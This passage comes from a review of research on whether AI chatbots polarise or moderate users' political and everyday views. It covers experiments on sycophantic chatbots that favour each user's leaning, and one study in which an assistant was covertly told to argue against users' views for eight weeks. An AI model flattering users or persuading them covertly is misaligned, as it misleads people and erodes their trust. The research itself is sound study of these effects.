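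Chatbots may not even need to disagree with users to moderate their views. *Beyond argumentation* describes two experiments with 5,000 participants in which a chatbot prompted people to spell out arguments for their own positions. This moderated extreme positions on several issues, including abortion and gun regulation, compared with groups whose chatbot only corrected their grammar. The approach is almost the reverse of Lord and colleagues' recommendation to consider the opposite. Perhaps people who have to defend a position notice how little they know about it.

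### People trust the chatbot that agrees with them

Disagreement may moderate people's views, but people don't like it. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK talk to GPT-5 for up to five minutes about a topic such as higher taxes on the rich or the use of animals in research. The researchers had told the model which side to take, so it agreed with some people and disagreed with others. People found the assistant more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion.

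They were wrong about the last of these. Eder and colleagues compared people's opinions before and after the conversation and found that they moved more when the assistant disagreed with them. Only 3% of participants started at the end of the scale, so a lack of room to move further can't explain much of this.

Regression to the mean could explain more of the difference. An opponent of taxing the rich might give a milder answer the second time regardless of what the assistant said. This would look like persuasion if the assistant had argued for the tax, and like a failure to persuade if it had argued against it. Everyone in the experiment talked to an assistant about their topic, so there was no comparison group for estimating how much of the difference arose this way.

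Rathje and colleagues also found that people consistently chose validating chatbots over disagreeing ones, and saw the validating ones as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. People's impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant is balanced. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed people after the UK's 2024 election, and 62% of those who had used chatbots for political information considered them politically neutral. Some of those chatbots may have seemed neutral only because they agreed with their users.

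Researchers worried about this before most of these experiments took place. In 2024, Nikhil Sharma and colleagues reported that people asked more one-sided questions with AI-powered search than with ordinary web search, and that the effect was stronger when the AI shared their opinion. They mainly studied what people look for (reading C). Later experiments, such as Rathje and colleagues', measured changes in people's views and separated the effect of facts from that of flattery.

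If users can choose their assistant, they may drift towards ones that agree with them, and companies may have a reason to supply such assistants. Experiments that assign people to a chatbot don't capture this drift. When people are free to choose, they can stop using a chatbot that disagrees with them, and it then can't moderate their views.

The party a chatbot appears to support may also matter. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to chatbots that presented themselves as supporters of one party or the other. Conversations reduced participants' dislike of the other party, and how polarised they thought the parties were, when the chatbot went against expectations by agreeing with a participant from the opposing party or disagreeing with one from its own. The second case resembles Sunstein's "surprising validator". Neither result concerns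 the gap between people's own views.

### One text for everyone

To test whether balanced answers polarise people through biased assimilation alone, researchers would have to give everyone the same answer. One recent experiment included a fixed text with arguments for both sides.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked Americans whether the country should admit fewer immigrants each year. Some talked to GPT-4o, which had instructions to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale. Others talked to a person from the opposing side who would earn $1 for changing their mind. A third group of about 280 people read a list of the arguments that the chatbot and the human persuaders could use, with one set for each side.

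All three groups moved roughly 10 percentage points closer to the middle, with no significant differences between them. On average, readers became more moderate after reading both sets of arguments, although biased readers could have accepted the arguments that suited them and rejected the rest.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every participant read something relevant, so there was no control group. Walter also excluded everyone who had chosen the midpoint at the start. The remaining participants could move to the middle on the second survey, but nobody could start there and move away, so some apparent moderation was likely even if the text had no effect. Finally, the arguments were meant to draw each side towards the centre, whereas a balanced answer about immigration would normally include the best case for each side.

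Walter's first experiment, which asked 811 Americans about US support for Ukraine, did have a comparison group. GPT-4o reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with a "neutral" chatbot, and a significant effect remained a month later. However, Walter had instructed the neutral chatbot to make people feel validated and more confident in their views. If it made some of them more extreme, as Rathje and colleagues' validating chatbot did, part of the 20-point difference came from the comparison group.

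The moderating effect of a single conversation lasted for a month, so a conversation that hardens people's views might have a lasting effect too. That would make it easier for small shifts to add up over repeated use.

The table shows how these experiments differ from a direct test.

| Experiment | Did everyone read the same answer? | Comparison group | Measure of opinion change |
|---|---|---|---|
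| Rathje and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | No | Talked about pets | Average extremity |
| Hewitt and colleagues | No | Talked about travel | Spread of views, gap between parties |
| Song and colleagues, balanced chatbot | No, but every reply gave both sides | None without a relevant conversation | Changes of stance |
| Walter, fixed text | Yes | None without relevant arguments | Distance from the middle |

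A direct test would combine the fixed text with an unrelated conversation as the control, and measure the gap between people who began on opposite sides. Guess and Coppock's experiments had nearly this design, though without a chatbot, and found that the gap widened little or not at all. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also measures divergence against a control group, but is about advice on decisions.

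Such a test would have to be large. Suppose the change in people's answers between two surveys, on a scale from 0 to 100, has a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that widens by 3 points, researchers would need about 3,100 people, half of them supporters and half opponents, with half of each camp reading the balanced answer. To detect a widening of 1.5 points, they would need about 12,500. In Rathje and colleagues' first experiment, the comparison between the ordinary chatbot and the control included only about 540 people.

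Researchers could add two groups, one that reads only the case in favour and one that reads only the case against. This would show how much weight each camp gives to welcome and unwelcome arguments when it forms an opinion, which ratings of the arguments don't measure. If people on both sides changed their views more after reading welcome arguments than unwelcome ones, and the balanced answer widened the gap between the camps by about as much as that difference predicts, biased assimilation would be the most likely cause. If the fixed answer left the gap unchanged but free conversation widened it, the cause would more likely be the assistant's replies or the users' questions.

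## Why did flattering advice bring opposing decisions closer together?

Flattering advice probably brought decisions closer together because the chatbot also gave people on both sides useful information, and the flattery was too weak to cancel it out. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, compared people who consulted a chatbot before making a decision with people who decided alone. The ordinary chatbot favoured whatever each person was already inclined to do, yet people who initially leaned opposite ways made more similar choices after using it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect flattery and allow for it. Their data only partly fit that explanation, and few of the decisions concerned politics.

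### Ten decisions each

In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each made 10 decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. The decisions included choosing how much of $3 to give a stranger, splitting $1,000 between savings and shares, and working out someone's tax bill. Real money was at stake in 24 of the 30.

For each decision, people read the problem and said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or talk to a more sycophantic one first. Each person went through each condition three or four times. The chats lasted two and a half to four minutes.

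Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o half the time and on GPT-5.2 the other half, with instructions to be friendly and keep replies to about two sentences. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". People started from a ready-made message that described the decision and gave their leaning. They could edit it, but their first message usually still showed which side they were on.

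To measure the flattery, the researchers listed 201 considerations that might come up, each favouring one side of a decision. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then read every conversation and recorded which ones the chatbot had raised. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised favoured the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

### How the gap is calculated

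In one question, people rated from 0 to 100 their support for a bill that would raise every household's income by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. If the chatbot gave a supporter three considerations for the bill and two against it, its share of supporting considerations would be 60%.

The averages below are invented, but they produce changes close to the real ones across all 30 decisions.

| | Leaned towards supporting | Leaned towards opposing | Gap |
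|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62 | 38 | 24 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 65 | 36 | 29 |

The researchers divide each gap by the standard deviation of the answers people gave without a chat, so they can compare this question with ones measured in dollars or hours. If that standard deviation is 30 points, the gap is 1.0 without a chat and 0.8 after a chat with the ordinary chatbot, a narrowing of 0.2. People in the no-chat condition also stated a leaning before they decided, so regression to the mean affects all three rows equally.

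In the real data, the gap between opposing decisions was 1.03 standard deviations without a chat, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth. The two sides moved towards each other by almost the same amount.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap in confidence about which side is right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
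| Average error on questions with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the choice on other questions | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The change of −0.03 could easily be due to chance, so the more sycophantic chatbot left people's choices about as far apart as no chat at all. But it made each side more confident that its own direction was right. This result fits Batista's worry that people leave a chatbot more confident but no better informed, more than it fits the fear that their choices will diverge.

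The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap on 25 of the 30 decisions, and on 10 of these the narrowing was at least weakly significant. The only comparable widening was on how much people would pay for coffee.

Two published conversations show how the chatbots differed. Both were with people inclined to put little of their $3 into a fund that three strangers would share. The ordinary chatbot worked out that each dollar contributed would bring back only 40 cents, but favoured giving a moderate amount when the participant asked what it would do. That person gave $1.61. The more sycophantic chatbot told the other participant that their experience of ungenerous people was a valuable guide, and that person gave nothing.

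### Most experts predicted the opposite

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked what would happen to the gap if the chatbot was sycophantic. Of these researchers, 82% predicted that the gap would widen, and only 10% predicted that it would narrow by at least as much as it did in the experiment. The registry entry, *AI sycophnacy and decision-making* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), shows that the survey closed on 15 April, about a month after the experiment ended. The survey offered prizes for accuracy only for more detailed forecasts about individual decisions.

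Although 85% of the experts correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, most were wrong about how users would respond. Even among those who predicted convergence, most thought flattery would backfire, perhaps by making people suspicious enough to think again. In that case, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence than the ordinary one, but it produced less. Only six experts predicted convergence and also expected extra flattery to reduce it.

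### If users expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a mathematical model in which people read flattering advice the way an employer reads a glowing reference. If every reference is glowing, the employer discounts some of the praise but still learns something about the candidate.

Suppose Priya thinks the best amount to invest in shares is $70 out of $100, and Sam thinks it is $30. The chatbot's honest estimate is $50, but it shifts its advice $10 towards each user, so it tells Priya $60 and Sam $40. Both expect this shift, so they undo it to get back to $50. If they give that estimate a quarter of the weight and their own view the rest, Priya moves to $65 and Sam to $35. The gap between them shrinks from $40 to $30, the same as if the chatbot hadn't flattered them and they hadn't expected it to.

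In general, the model gives

change in gap = weight on advice × (2 × unexpected flattery − original gap)

Unexpected flattery is the chatbot's actual shift minus the shift the user expects. The table applies the formula to Priya and Sam.

| Chatbot's shift | Shift they expect | Priya | Sam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $65 | $35 | $30 |
| $30 | $10 | $70 | $30 | $40 |
| $10 | $0 | $67.50 | $32.50 | $35 |
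| $30 | $0 | $72.50 | $27.50 | $45 |

The first two rows match the experiment. An ordinary amount of flattery leaves the convergence intact, while a surprising amount cancels it.

But the gap also shrinks in the third row, where Priya and Sam take the flattery at face value. Advice of $60 is less than the $70 Priya had in mind, so it lowers her figure. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that people discount flattery. The lean may have been too small to outweigh the information. The condition b + k > 1 implies the same for a user with no bias of her own, because the assistant pushes her outwards only if its answer is more extreme than her view.

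### Did people learn something?

There is fairly good evidence that the chatbot conveyed useful information. People made smaller errors on the seven questions with a correct answer after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Across the ordinary chatbot's conversations, the gap was about 0.09 standard deviations narrower for each additional checkable fact. On questions with a correct answer, the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations narrower when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer.

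Extra thinking time doesn't seem to explain the result, because convergence was unrelated to how long people chatted or how many questions the chatbot asked them. Flattery didn't make opposing arguments more persuasive either; they had about the same effect whether or not the chatbot also raised many supporting ones.

Each supporting argument was associated with a gap about 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each opposing argument with a gap about 0.24 narrower. The association was about three quarters as large for opposing arguments, which is consistent with mild biased assimilation, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The researchers also didn't assign the arguments at random, and people who were surest of their leaning may have led the chatbot to agree with them more.

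The most likely reason flattering advice brought decisions closer together is that both sides also received the same facts. Someone inclined to give generously to the shared fund and someone inclined to give nothing can both learn that a dollar brings back 40 cents. If people had only added up the arguments for and against, the chatbot should have driven them apart, because it mostly raised arguments for what each person already favoured.

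### Did people discount the flattery?

The evidence is mixed. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who use AI at least weekly, and by 0.10 among those who use it less often. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users have learned how much flattery to expect, while occasional users believe more of it.

If so, the more sycophantic chatbot should also have swayed occasional users more easily and left them further apart than regular users. But the gap changed by −0.03 in both groups. A simpler explanation is that regular users give more weight to whatever a chatbot tells them. In the model, a greater weight increases both how much ordinary advice brings decisions together and how much of that convergence extra flattery can undo. Regular users also rated the conversations as clearly more useful than occasional users did.

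Another measure of experience, whether people use AI for personal advice, fits the discounting explanation better. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap shrank by 0.11 among people who do and grew by 0.07 among those who don't, a statistically significant difference. The two groups hardly differed with the ordinary chatbot.

People who named sycophancy as one of AI's main drawbacks converged no more than anyone else, though they should have been the best at allowing for it. The Decoder reports a similar puzzle in Cheng and colleagues' work on personal disputes, where telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human did not protect them from its influence. If people expect more flattery from chatbots than from other people, the label should have made them more cautious.

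Researchers could test directly whether people learn to discount flattery by having them use the more sycophantic chatbot for several weeks. If they do, the convergence should return. In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot's effect showed no trend over the ten decisions, but most people finished those in about an hour and did not know which version they were using.

### Whether real assistants flatter more

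To check whether the chatbots people use at home are more sycophantic than their ordinary chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the ready-made opening messages, one for each side of each decision, to 102 other models from 17 companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and their more sycophantic version went far beyond the existing models. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones overall. Making three of the models reason for longer before they answered changed the share of supporting considerations by only a few percentage points.

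This comparison covers first replies to new users. Most of the models also ran with the experiment's own instructions, although the researchers included replies collected from ChatGPT itself. An assistant with months of memory about a user could behave differently.

The experiment found no customer demand that would lead companies to add more flattery. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of 5) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03), and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but all three favour the less sycophantic chatbot. People also liked GPT-5.2 better than GPT-4o, and with ordinary instructions GPT-5.2 narrowed the gap at least as much.

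Rathje and colleagues' participants did prefer validating chatbots, but the alternative was a chatbot that disagreed with them. Here, both chatbots agreed with people, and one agreed more. People may want some validation but have little use for more.

### How far the result reaches

Only two of the 30 decisions concerned government policy. One was the inflation bill, which the researchers described as the joint work of Democrats and Republicans, so that neither party's supporters had a reason to reject it. The other was how much the government should spend to cure an illness that would make 100 people sick for a month. Few people see their view on either as part of their political identity.

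Participants in this experiment had also formed their leanings only moments earlier. They had just read about dividing barrels of water between summer and autumn, so they had a lot to learn from a chatbot and little reason to defend a view. Someone who has argued about abortion for 20 years has probably heard most of what a chatbot could tell her. That may be why Rathje and colleagues' ordinary chatbot had no clear effect on political views in either direction.

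The eight decisions with a moral side are a little closer to politics. On those, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations, but the margin of error runs from a narrowing of 0.21 to a widening of 0.07, so the moral decisions alone don't establish convergence. On the other decisions, it narrowed the gap by 0.16, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

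Personal conflicts may also be an exception, given Cheng and colleagues' results on quarrels. But according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, that study compared sycophantic AI with AI that was critical but polite. The more sycophantic chatbot in the decision experiment also did worse than the less sycophantic one, so the two results are compatible. Without a group that got no AI advice, we can't tell whether sycophantic chatbots made people more stubborn about their quarrels or only failed to make them less stubborn.

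The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of repeated conversations. People talked about each decision once, for about three minutes, made their choice straight away and did not return to it. A chatbot may keep agreeing with someone long after it has run out of new facts about a question, so the fifth conversation could have a different effect from the first. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users, by contrast, went wrong over as many as 100 rounds.

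### What it means for answers that lean

In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot had information about which side each person was on, and its answers favoured that side, but the two sides' decisions still moved closer together. This shows that leaning towards each user, as in reading B, is not enough to make users diverge. An audit that finds this lean therefore hasn't shown that users are diverging.

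However, raising the share of supporting considerations from 62% to 77% undid about 0.18 standard deviations of convergence, or 0.012 per percentage point. Comparing individual decisions gives almost the same rate. If that rate also held below 62%, a chatbot that raised equal numbers of considerations on each side would have narrowed the gap by about 0.36 instead of 0.22. If it held above 77%, the gap would start to widen at about 80%. Both figures are extrapolations from short chats about unfamiliar problems.

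Discounting protects people less against reading B than against open flattery. The chatbots in this experiment were noticeably agreeable, so people had a reason to be wary. They have no such reason when an answer seems balanced, and Jiang and colleagues' participants greatly underestimated how far a chatbot had moved towards them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, such users are like Priya and Sam in the third row of the table. They still converge if the lean is small, but by less than they would if they knew about the lean.

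The experiment provides no evidence about reading A, because people on opposite sides received different answers. Adding a chatbot that gave everyone the same balanced reply would test that reading, and would also show how much the ordinary chatbot's lean had reduced convergence.

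## Does long use push a population apart or pull it together?

Experiments lasting several weeks have found little sign that people's opinions move apart or together. None of them tested the case that worries people most, a personalised assistant that favours its user's side on political questions they keep returning to. The nearest substitutes were a customisable news app and social media feeds, which mostly left people's opinions about as far apart as before. Others predict that millions of people will come to agree because they consult a few similar AI models, but the evidence for this comes mainly from simulated users and mathematical models.

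### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued back

Shomik Jain, who led the study of students' chat histories, describes a typical version of the worry in MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. He says that if you talk to a model for a long time and start to outsource your thinking to it, "you may find yourself in ...".

The closest thing to a long-run test is an experiment on covert persuasion, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and most of the other features of a commercial one. Registered voters recruited in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks, ending in late September 2026.

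In the stealth group, the assistant had instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant. At the end, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

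Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open argument moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects equal changes in support of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The stealth effect stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations in the weekly surveys, with no upward trend. If small shifts added up, it should have grown from week to week. Velez and colleagues also used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each would give the assistant. The third predicted to give the most openings had an average of 1.87 conversations containing a persuasive argument, against 0.78 for the third predicted to give the fewest, but their views moved no further.

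This may be partly because the effects fade. The stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had given the assistant a chance to influence them in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so in the previous seven days. The researchers ran this analysis after the fact, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. But the pattern fits Coppock's finding that much of an article's effect disappears within ten days.

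Exposure was very low, though. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the home page, 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. One or two short mentions in eight weeks is hardly repetition, so the experiment is better evidence that chances to bring up the topic are rare than that repeated arguments have no effect.

The assistant also argued against its users' views, which would bring the two sides closer together. Opponents of basic income moved 0.057 standard deviations towards it and supporters moved 0.022 away, so the gap between them should have narrowed by about 0.08. An assistant that quietly argued for each user's view might widen the gap by a similar amount, or by less if people had already heard most of their own side's arguments.

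Users would probably also be less likely to notice or reject bias in an assistant that leans towards them. People in the stealth group rated their assistant as slightly more biased than people with the ordinary one did, and were less willing to keep using it. By contrast, Rathje and colleagues' participants saw validating chatbots as unbiased, so an assistant that leans towards its users might not drive them away.

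A smaller test in the same experiment is closer to reading B, in which answers look balanced but lean. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They instructed it to give some participants a balanced account of the pros and cons, and to present social media more favourably to others. The favourable version left people's views 0.168 standard deviations more positive than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slant can therefore still affect people's views weeks later when they have discussed the topic directly. But this slant was the same for everyone who received it, so it would shift opinion without dividing it.

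### How often the same topic comes up

The pessimistic case depends on people returning to the same question many times. On Velez and colleagues' platform, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion, 0.3% about immigration and 0.7% about the war in Iran. At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss immigration once or twice a year and abortion about once every five years.

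Broader political topics come up more often. In an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude from late September 2026, which Velez and colleagues cite, about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. For the same person, that would be roughly one conversation every two weeks. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation, even though the midterms were weeks away.

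These are averages, and a few enthusiasts probably account for many of the political conversations. For them, shifts on a single topic could add up. But Velez and colleagues point out that these users probably follow politics closely, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade. For most others, a lean would have to go the same way on many topics to have much effect.

Anyone with the data from the groups that used the ordinary assistant could check whether supporters and opponents of basic income drifted apart over the eight weeks. Participants in these groups answered a question about it nearly every week. Those who already used AI could also give the assistant a summary of their preferences from their previous chatbot, so it knew something about them from the start. But the experiment had no group without an assistant, so it would be hard to separate the effect of using one from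 regression to the mean or news events.

### Long trials that measured other things

Several other recent trials lasted long enough to be useful but focused on other outcomes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of the model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters or UK policy debates, and gave the model access to earlier conversations for only some of them. In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had only one conversation during the month.

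This trial has nearly the design the question requires, because it varies both memory and the amount of use. But Kirk and colleagues were studying whether people become attached to a friendly chatbot, so their main outcomes were attachment and wellbeing. Memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. Repeating the trial with questions about policy at the start and end would show whether memory affects people's opinions.

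*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) has the right comparison groups. Its 1,400 American participants discussed personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship, with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI in 12 conversations over three weeks, or used no AI at all. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people got relationship advice from models with or without personal information about them. Their impressions of the model changed mainly because of repeated use, and less because of personalisation. If the same is true of politics, researchers who compare only the first and last day of use could easily mistake the effect of repeated use for an effect of personalisation.

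Other long studies are about dislike of the other side. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), for example, includes a study of 1,104 Democrats, about half of whom spent five minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican. The researchers measured how warmly the Democrats felt towards Republicans.

Records of ordinary use could fill some of the gap, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that much of this data belongs to the companies that run the chatbots. Researchers can use conversations that people have published or donated. These show how people really behave, but researchers can't tell from them whether the chatbot changed someone's views or the person's views were already changing and altered the conversation.

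### News rewritten to suit the reader

*News Customization with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing adapted text over several weeks, using a news app. The study used GPT-4o to rewrite Associated Press stories in several versions, including a liberal one, a conservative one and one with the opinion taken out. The main facts stayed the same, but the emphasis changed. For a story from the Biden years, the conservative version might report that inflation was still above its target, and the liberal version that it was well below its peak. When people compared a political version with the standard one, they correctly identified the slant about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

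In late 2024 and early 2025, 3,478 Americans downloaded the app. Some could choose between versions. The rest got one version at random and did not know there were others. The researchers paid everyone to use the app for 10 days, then made use optional for another 10, and surveyed them after each period.

When people could choose a political version, Democrats spent 24% of their time on the liberal one and Republicans 25% on the conservative one. They hardly ever used the feature to see how the other side would tell a story. But both parties spent nearly 40% of their time on the standard version, more than on their own side's. In a separate group offered a facts-only version but no political ones, people spent 46% of their time on it.

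Chopra and colleagues found that being able to choose had almost no effect on polarisation, measured both as dislike of the other party and as how consistently people took their own side on five issues, including immigration and gun control. This held whichever single version they used for comparison.

The result counts against a large effect from choosing slanted news, but people again read little of it. They used the app for about four minutes a day, or 40 minutes over the 10 paid days. A typical Democrat would have spent perhaps 10 of those minutes on liberal versions. The people who unknowingly read only liberal or only conservative news saw more slant, but the researchers had assigned the slant at random, so it opposed readers' politics as often as it matched them.

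The app also differs from an assistant in ways that could matter. Everyone saw the same list of stories, so nobody could ask one-sided questions. Readers who chose a political version saw it labelled as such, which gave them a reason to be wary. And the app couldn't answer a reader who objected to a story.

### What experiments on feeds suggest

Social media feeds adapted to their users long before chatbots did, and researchers have tested whether this polarises people. Around the 2020 US election, Brendan Nyhan, Jaime Settle and colleagues reduced how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources. Their 2023 paper, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that this did not measurably reduce polarisation. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues published experiments on filter bubbles, in which recommendations narrow to what suits the viewer. Using a setting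 modelled on YouTube, they found that short-term exposure had limited effects on polarisation.

Chopra and colleagues combined results from experiments that changed either how much news people consumed or how well it matched their politics. On average, these changes had almost no effect on dislike of the other side or on disagreement about issues.

One Facebook experiment gives more support to the worry. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2024), which presents a study first published in 2021, found that Facebook's algorithm showed people less news from outlets that challenged their views. Levy argues that this could increase polarisation, because news from the other side made people dislike the opposing party less. That news didn't change their political opinions, though, so the result doesn't show that the algorithm widens the gap between people's views.

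The Facebook result also leaves open whether the feed contributed to polarisation earlier. If years of like-minded posts have already hardened someone's opinions, a few months with fewer of them may not soften those opinions.

An assistant might have more influence than a feed for two main reasons. First, it puts everything in its own words, and many users consider it neutral. In a feed, readers often know the loyalties of the people and outlets posting, so a conservative can dismiss a liberal newspaper on sight. Second, an assistant can respond to the particular objection that is stopping someone from agreeing, which no post can do.

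On the other hand, a feed shows politics to people who never asked for it, often many times a day, while most users of an assistant see political material only when they bring up the subject. Someone whose feed and assistant both lean strongly would probably see far more slanted material in the feed. If the effect of that exposure is hard to detect, the effect of an occasional answer will be even harder to detect.

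*Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) found in a large Facebook experiment that prompting people to choose their news sources made their selection less partisan, and that the change lasted. People may end up with slanted news partly out of habit, because they never reconsider what they follow. An assistant could similarly ask users from time to time whether they want it to take their politics into account, instead of inferring the answer from old conversations.

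### Can a few similar models pull people together?

Long use may pull a population together because a few companies' models answer a large share of everyone's questions. John Burn-Murdoch makes this case in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026). He compares chatbots to radio and television, which gave experts and elites most of the airtime.

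He tested the idea with tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society, which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies as coming from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. Every chatbot he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. On average, hardliners on both sides moved away from the extremes even when the chatbot had information about their politics. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism.

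James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that language models played all the users, and that half of them were told what to believe based on survey answers. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the user's first opinion (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%).

Rosen-Birch objects that nothing justifies the 20%. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in Science in which researchers told chatbots to persuade people, and most chatbots have no such instruction. Rosen-Birch also doubts that one language model's response to another shows how a person would respond. His complaint that the analysis ignores sycophancy seems unfair, because Burn-Murdoch says he accounted for it and reports results for chatbots that have information about a user's leanings.

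The averaging matters even more than the choice of 20%. It is the same as Dandekar and colleagues' rule with b set to 0, so it leaves out biased assimilation.

Suppose a supporter of some policy is at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and gets an answer at 0.7, while an opponent at 0.1 gets one at 0.3. If each gives 80% weight to their own view and 20% to the answer, they move to 0.86 and 0.14, so the gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.72. If b were 1 instead, the same answers would move them to about 0.91 and 0.09, and the gap would grow to 0.82. Burn-Murdoch's analysis is therefore useful evidence about what chatbots say to people with strong views, but we can't tell from it what those people will think afterwards.

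His finding about the replies is plausible, since the Princeton researchers measured a small lean in real accounts. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also provides some evidence of convergence among real people. The ordinary chatbot brought opposing decisions closer together, more so for people who use AI at least weekly, though few of those decisions were political.

*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, also criticises Burn-Murdoch, saying he offers no evidence that social media is populist. Burn-Murdoch does refer to an earlier analysis of his own, which found that people on the radical left and right post more than their share. Chatbots could pull people together even if feeds don't drive them apart, so it matters little here whether he is right about social media.

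### A slant that everyone shares

If the most popular models lean the same way, they could change public opinion without polarising it. The invented figures below illustrate this with two camps of equal size that rate a policy from 0 to 100. Each person gives 10% weight to an assistant's answer and 90% to their own view, with no biased assimilation.

| | Supporters | Opponents | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
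| Before | 80 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Everyone gets answers at 50 | 77 | 23 | 50 | 54 |
| Everyone gets answers at 60 | 78 | 24 | 51 | 54 |
| Supporters get answers at 60, opponents at 40 | 78 | 22 | 50 | 56 |

The gap shrinks by the same amount whether the shared answer is at 50 or 60. The slant shows up only in the average, which rises by one point. A study that measured only polarisation would miss this shift, even though it could decide a close referendum.

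In the last row, each camp uses an assistant that leans its way, as could happen if conservatives chose Grok and liberals chose ChatGPT. The gap still shrinks at first, because both assistants are milder than their users. With repeated use, however, supporters would settle at 60 and opponents at 40, so the camps would remain 20 points apart. Burn-Murdoch says his results hold after he accounts for which party's supporters use which chatbot.

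The prediction that a shared slant makes users converge relies on people treating an answer as a verdict to move towards. They may instead add up arguments rather than average opinions. Suppose they do, nobody is biased, and every answer contains slightly stronger arguments for the policy than against it. Both camps then move towards the policy by the same amount in log-odds, so neither the slant nor the balanced part of the answer brings them together. The gap in how sure they are might shrink or grow slightly in percentage points, depending on where they started, but there would be no general pull towards agreement.

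### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Convergence isn't necessarily good. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a model in which everyone eventually agrees, and ask whether that shared answer is right. Like Dandekar and colleagues, they start from DeGroot's rule of repeated averaging, but they add an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them.

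Each person starts with one piece of evidence about an unknown number, and all the pieces are equally good. In every round, people average the estimates of those they listen to with the AI's current answer. Developers then retrain the AI, so its next answer is a mix of its last answer and what people now believe. The best possible estimate is the simple average of all the original evidence. The paper's "learning gap" is the distance between that average and what people finally believe.

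An invented example that follows these rules shows what can go wrong. Two thirds of a population are in a majority group, whose evidence suggests that a new tax would cost 60,000 jobs. The minority's evidence suggests 30,000, so the best estimate is 50,000. People in the majority give 90% of their weight to their own group, people in the minority give 80% to theirs, and both give the rest to the other group. Without an AI, both groups eventually settle on 50,000.

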